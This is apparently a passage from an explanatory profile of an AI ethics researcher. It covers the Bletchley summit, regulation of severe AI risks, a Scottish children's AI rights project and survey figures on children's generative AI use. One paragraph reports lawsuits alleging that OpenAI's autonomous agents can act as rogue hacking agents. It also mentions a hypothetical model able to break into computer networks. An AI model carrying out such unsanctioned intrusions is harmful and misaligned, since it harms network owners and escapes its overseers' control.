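Britain had sought international agreement before, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. When the government announced the summit that June, Aitken complained that technology firms dominated the announcement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft attended, but the government's final list of participants had roughly as many universities, research institutes and campaign groups as companies. It included Aitken's employer and the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group known for its work on racial bias in facial recognition.

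A place on the summit's guest list didn't guarantee influence. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, argued in an open letter that week that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. On the final evening, Rishi Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage. The declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU mentions bias, privacy and transparency but concentrates on the most advanced models. Aitken had good reason to worry about whose concerns would come first, even though companies weren't the only participants.

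### Would her rules cover severe risks?

People who worry about advanced models could object that rules for present harms will miss the worst dangers. The AI Act's high-risk category and Britain's sector regulators both start from what a system is used for. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. It may fall outside every regulator's sector, and auditing hiring software for bias wouldn't reveal the danger.

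One reply is that accountability and transparency help with both kinds of risk, and the suits against OpenAI offer some support for this. They cover rogue AI agents as well as harm to children, though they rest largely on ordinary consumer protection law. "No law has an AI exemption," the privacy group EPIC wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of the legal demands would restrict self-improving AI unless its developer could show that it was aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

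But lawsuits usually follow damage, and no court could remedy a large enough catastrophe. For severe risks, somebody has to test a model before its release and be able to block the release. Aitken's well-informed regulators could do this, although she didn't ask for such a power in either 2023 interview. Britain may soon have part of that power. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the powers are as broad as Smith describes, inspectors could look for discrimination as well as hacking ability.

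## How has her message changed since 2023?

Aitken's main public subject has shifted from the risk of extinction from AI to children, but she was working on children and AI well before extinction was in the news. In a foreword to Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026), Steph Wright, head of the Scottish AI Alliance, dates the first talks about a Scottish children's project to autumn 2021. At the time, Aitken and her Turing Institute colleague Morgan Briggs were working on guidance about AI and children for UNICEF. In *Engaging children with AI ethics* (2022), Aitken and Briggs argued that teaching children about AI should prepare them to be a "critical public" as well as a future workforce.

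In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, Aitken gave a print interview to The Sunday Post, a Scottish newspaper, ahead of the Scottish AI Summit in Glasgow. She welcomed the attention ChatGPT had brought to AI, saying it was "really great that these discussions are happening much more in the public", though she said many of the issues were old. Twelve children were due to speak at the summit, and she called children "the most impacted group but ... typically left out of conversations" about how AI is developed and governed.

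Her criticism of fear as a sales technique also seems to predate the extinction statement. Her session on hype and the "fear factor" was almost certainly at that same summit, since the Scottish AI Summit biography beside it mentions an award for 2023.

### The summer of 2023

In March she had welcomed interest in what AI means for everyday life. Consistent with that, by June she was complaining that the public's attention had gone to extinction instead. She now spent much of her press comments, her New Scientist article and the devmio interview explaining why she thought this was the wrong subject.

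She may also have given audiences more than one explanation for the extinction story. In the devmio interview she blamed Big Tech. According to the organisers' summary of her Thinking Digital talk, which is in their words, she blamed for-profit media, where sensational claims bring in views, clicks and revenue. The page is undated, but it calls her an Ethics Fellow, and she was a Senior Ethics Fellow by September 2024, so the talk was probably before then.

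Her work with children continued throughout, though national newspapers were more interested in her views on superintelligence. The first report from the Scottish project came out that same summer. The Scottish AI Alliance quoted her, as project lead, saying she hoped it would guide policymakers and developers towards "child-centred AI".

### The Scottish children's project

Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's rights charity, ran the project with the Turing Institute and the Scottish AI Alliance from 2022 to 2025. The institute paid for the first stage, according to Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2023), and the Alliance paid for the rest. 140 children aged 8 to 12 took part, and most of the work was with 116 of them, in four school classes in Glasgow, Edinburgh, the Stirling area and Shetland.

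The first stage covered what AI is and what rights children have. It took longer than planned because the subject was so complicated. In the second stage, each class spent a day with an organisation using or developing AI, such as a health service team working on diagnostic tools, and another day making art about it with a local artist. Three children from each class acted as "Investigators", who compared findings across the four schools and spoke at the summits.

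The children ended with 12 calls to action. They wanted limits on the data companies collect about them, and didn't want that data used to train AI without being asked. They also wanted AI on the curriculum, and wanted it to support teachers rather than replace them.

The clearest results have been in education. Children's Parliament joined a group writing a framework for teaching about AI in Scottish schools, and Judy Robertson, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, credits the charity's campaigning with putting children's rights at the centre of the framework. Teachers and others downloaded the project's teaching materials 4,722 times in six months, according to the charity's own report, which says it is too early to know how the materials have affected pupils. The calls about data are harder to act on from Scotland, because the companies that run the main chatbots are elsewhere and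 had no part in the project.

### The study of children and generative AI

Most of the figures Aitken quotes in her later appearances come from The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2025). It reports the results of two online surveys, one of 780 British children aged 8 to 12 and their parents or carers, and the other of 1,001 teachers. A different team at the institute wrote it, and Aitken isn't an author. The research also included a series of workshops with 40 children aged 9 to 11 in two Scottish state schools, which Aitken's team ran with Children's Parliament. The LEGO Group funded both the surveys and the workshops.

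| Survey question | Result |
|---|---|
| Children who had used generative AI | 22% |
| Private school pupils who had used it | 52% |
| State school pupils who had used it | 18% |
| Young users who used ChatGPT | 58% |
| Parents worried about inappropriate content | 82% |
| Parents worried about cheating at school | 41% |
| Teachers worried about pupils' critical thinking | 72% |

Aitken often mentions that children with additional learning needs are more likely than other children to use generative AI for company or advice. Among children who used it, 39% of those with such needs had asked for personal advice, compared with 16% of the others, and 37% had used it to chat and keep themselves company, compared with 22%.

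These groups are small, though. Only about 170 of the 780 children had used generative AI, and the percentages given for ChatGPT imply that roughly 35 of those had additional learning needs. If so, the 39% is about 14 children. That is a good reason for the further research Aitken asks for, but it is weak evidence of how common the habit is.

Children in the workshops could make things with generative AI or with paint, collage and modelling clay, and they overwhelmingly chose the art materials. She seems to enjoy this finding most. Some children were upset that the image generator kept producing white people. Others stopped wanting to use AI when they learned how much energy and water it needs.

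I would be cautious about how far the preference for paint generalises. -->
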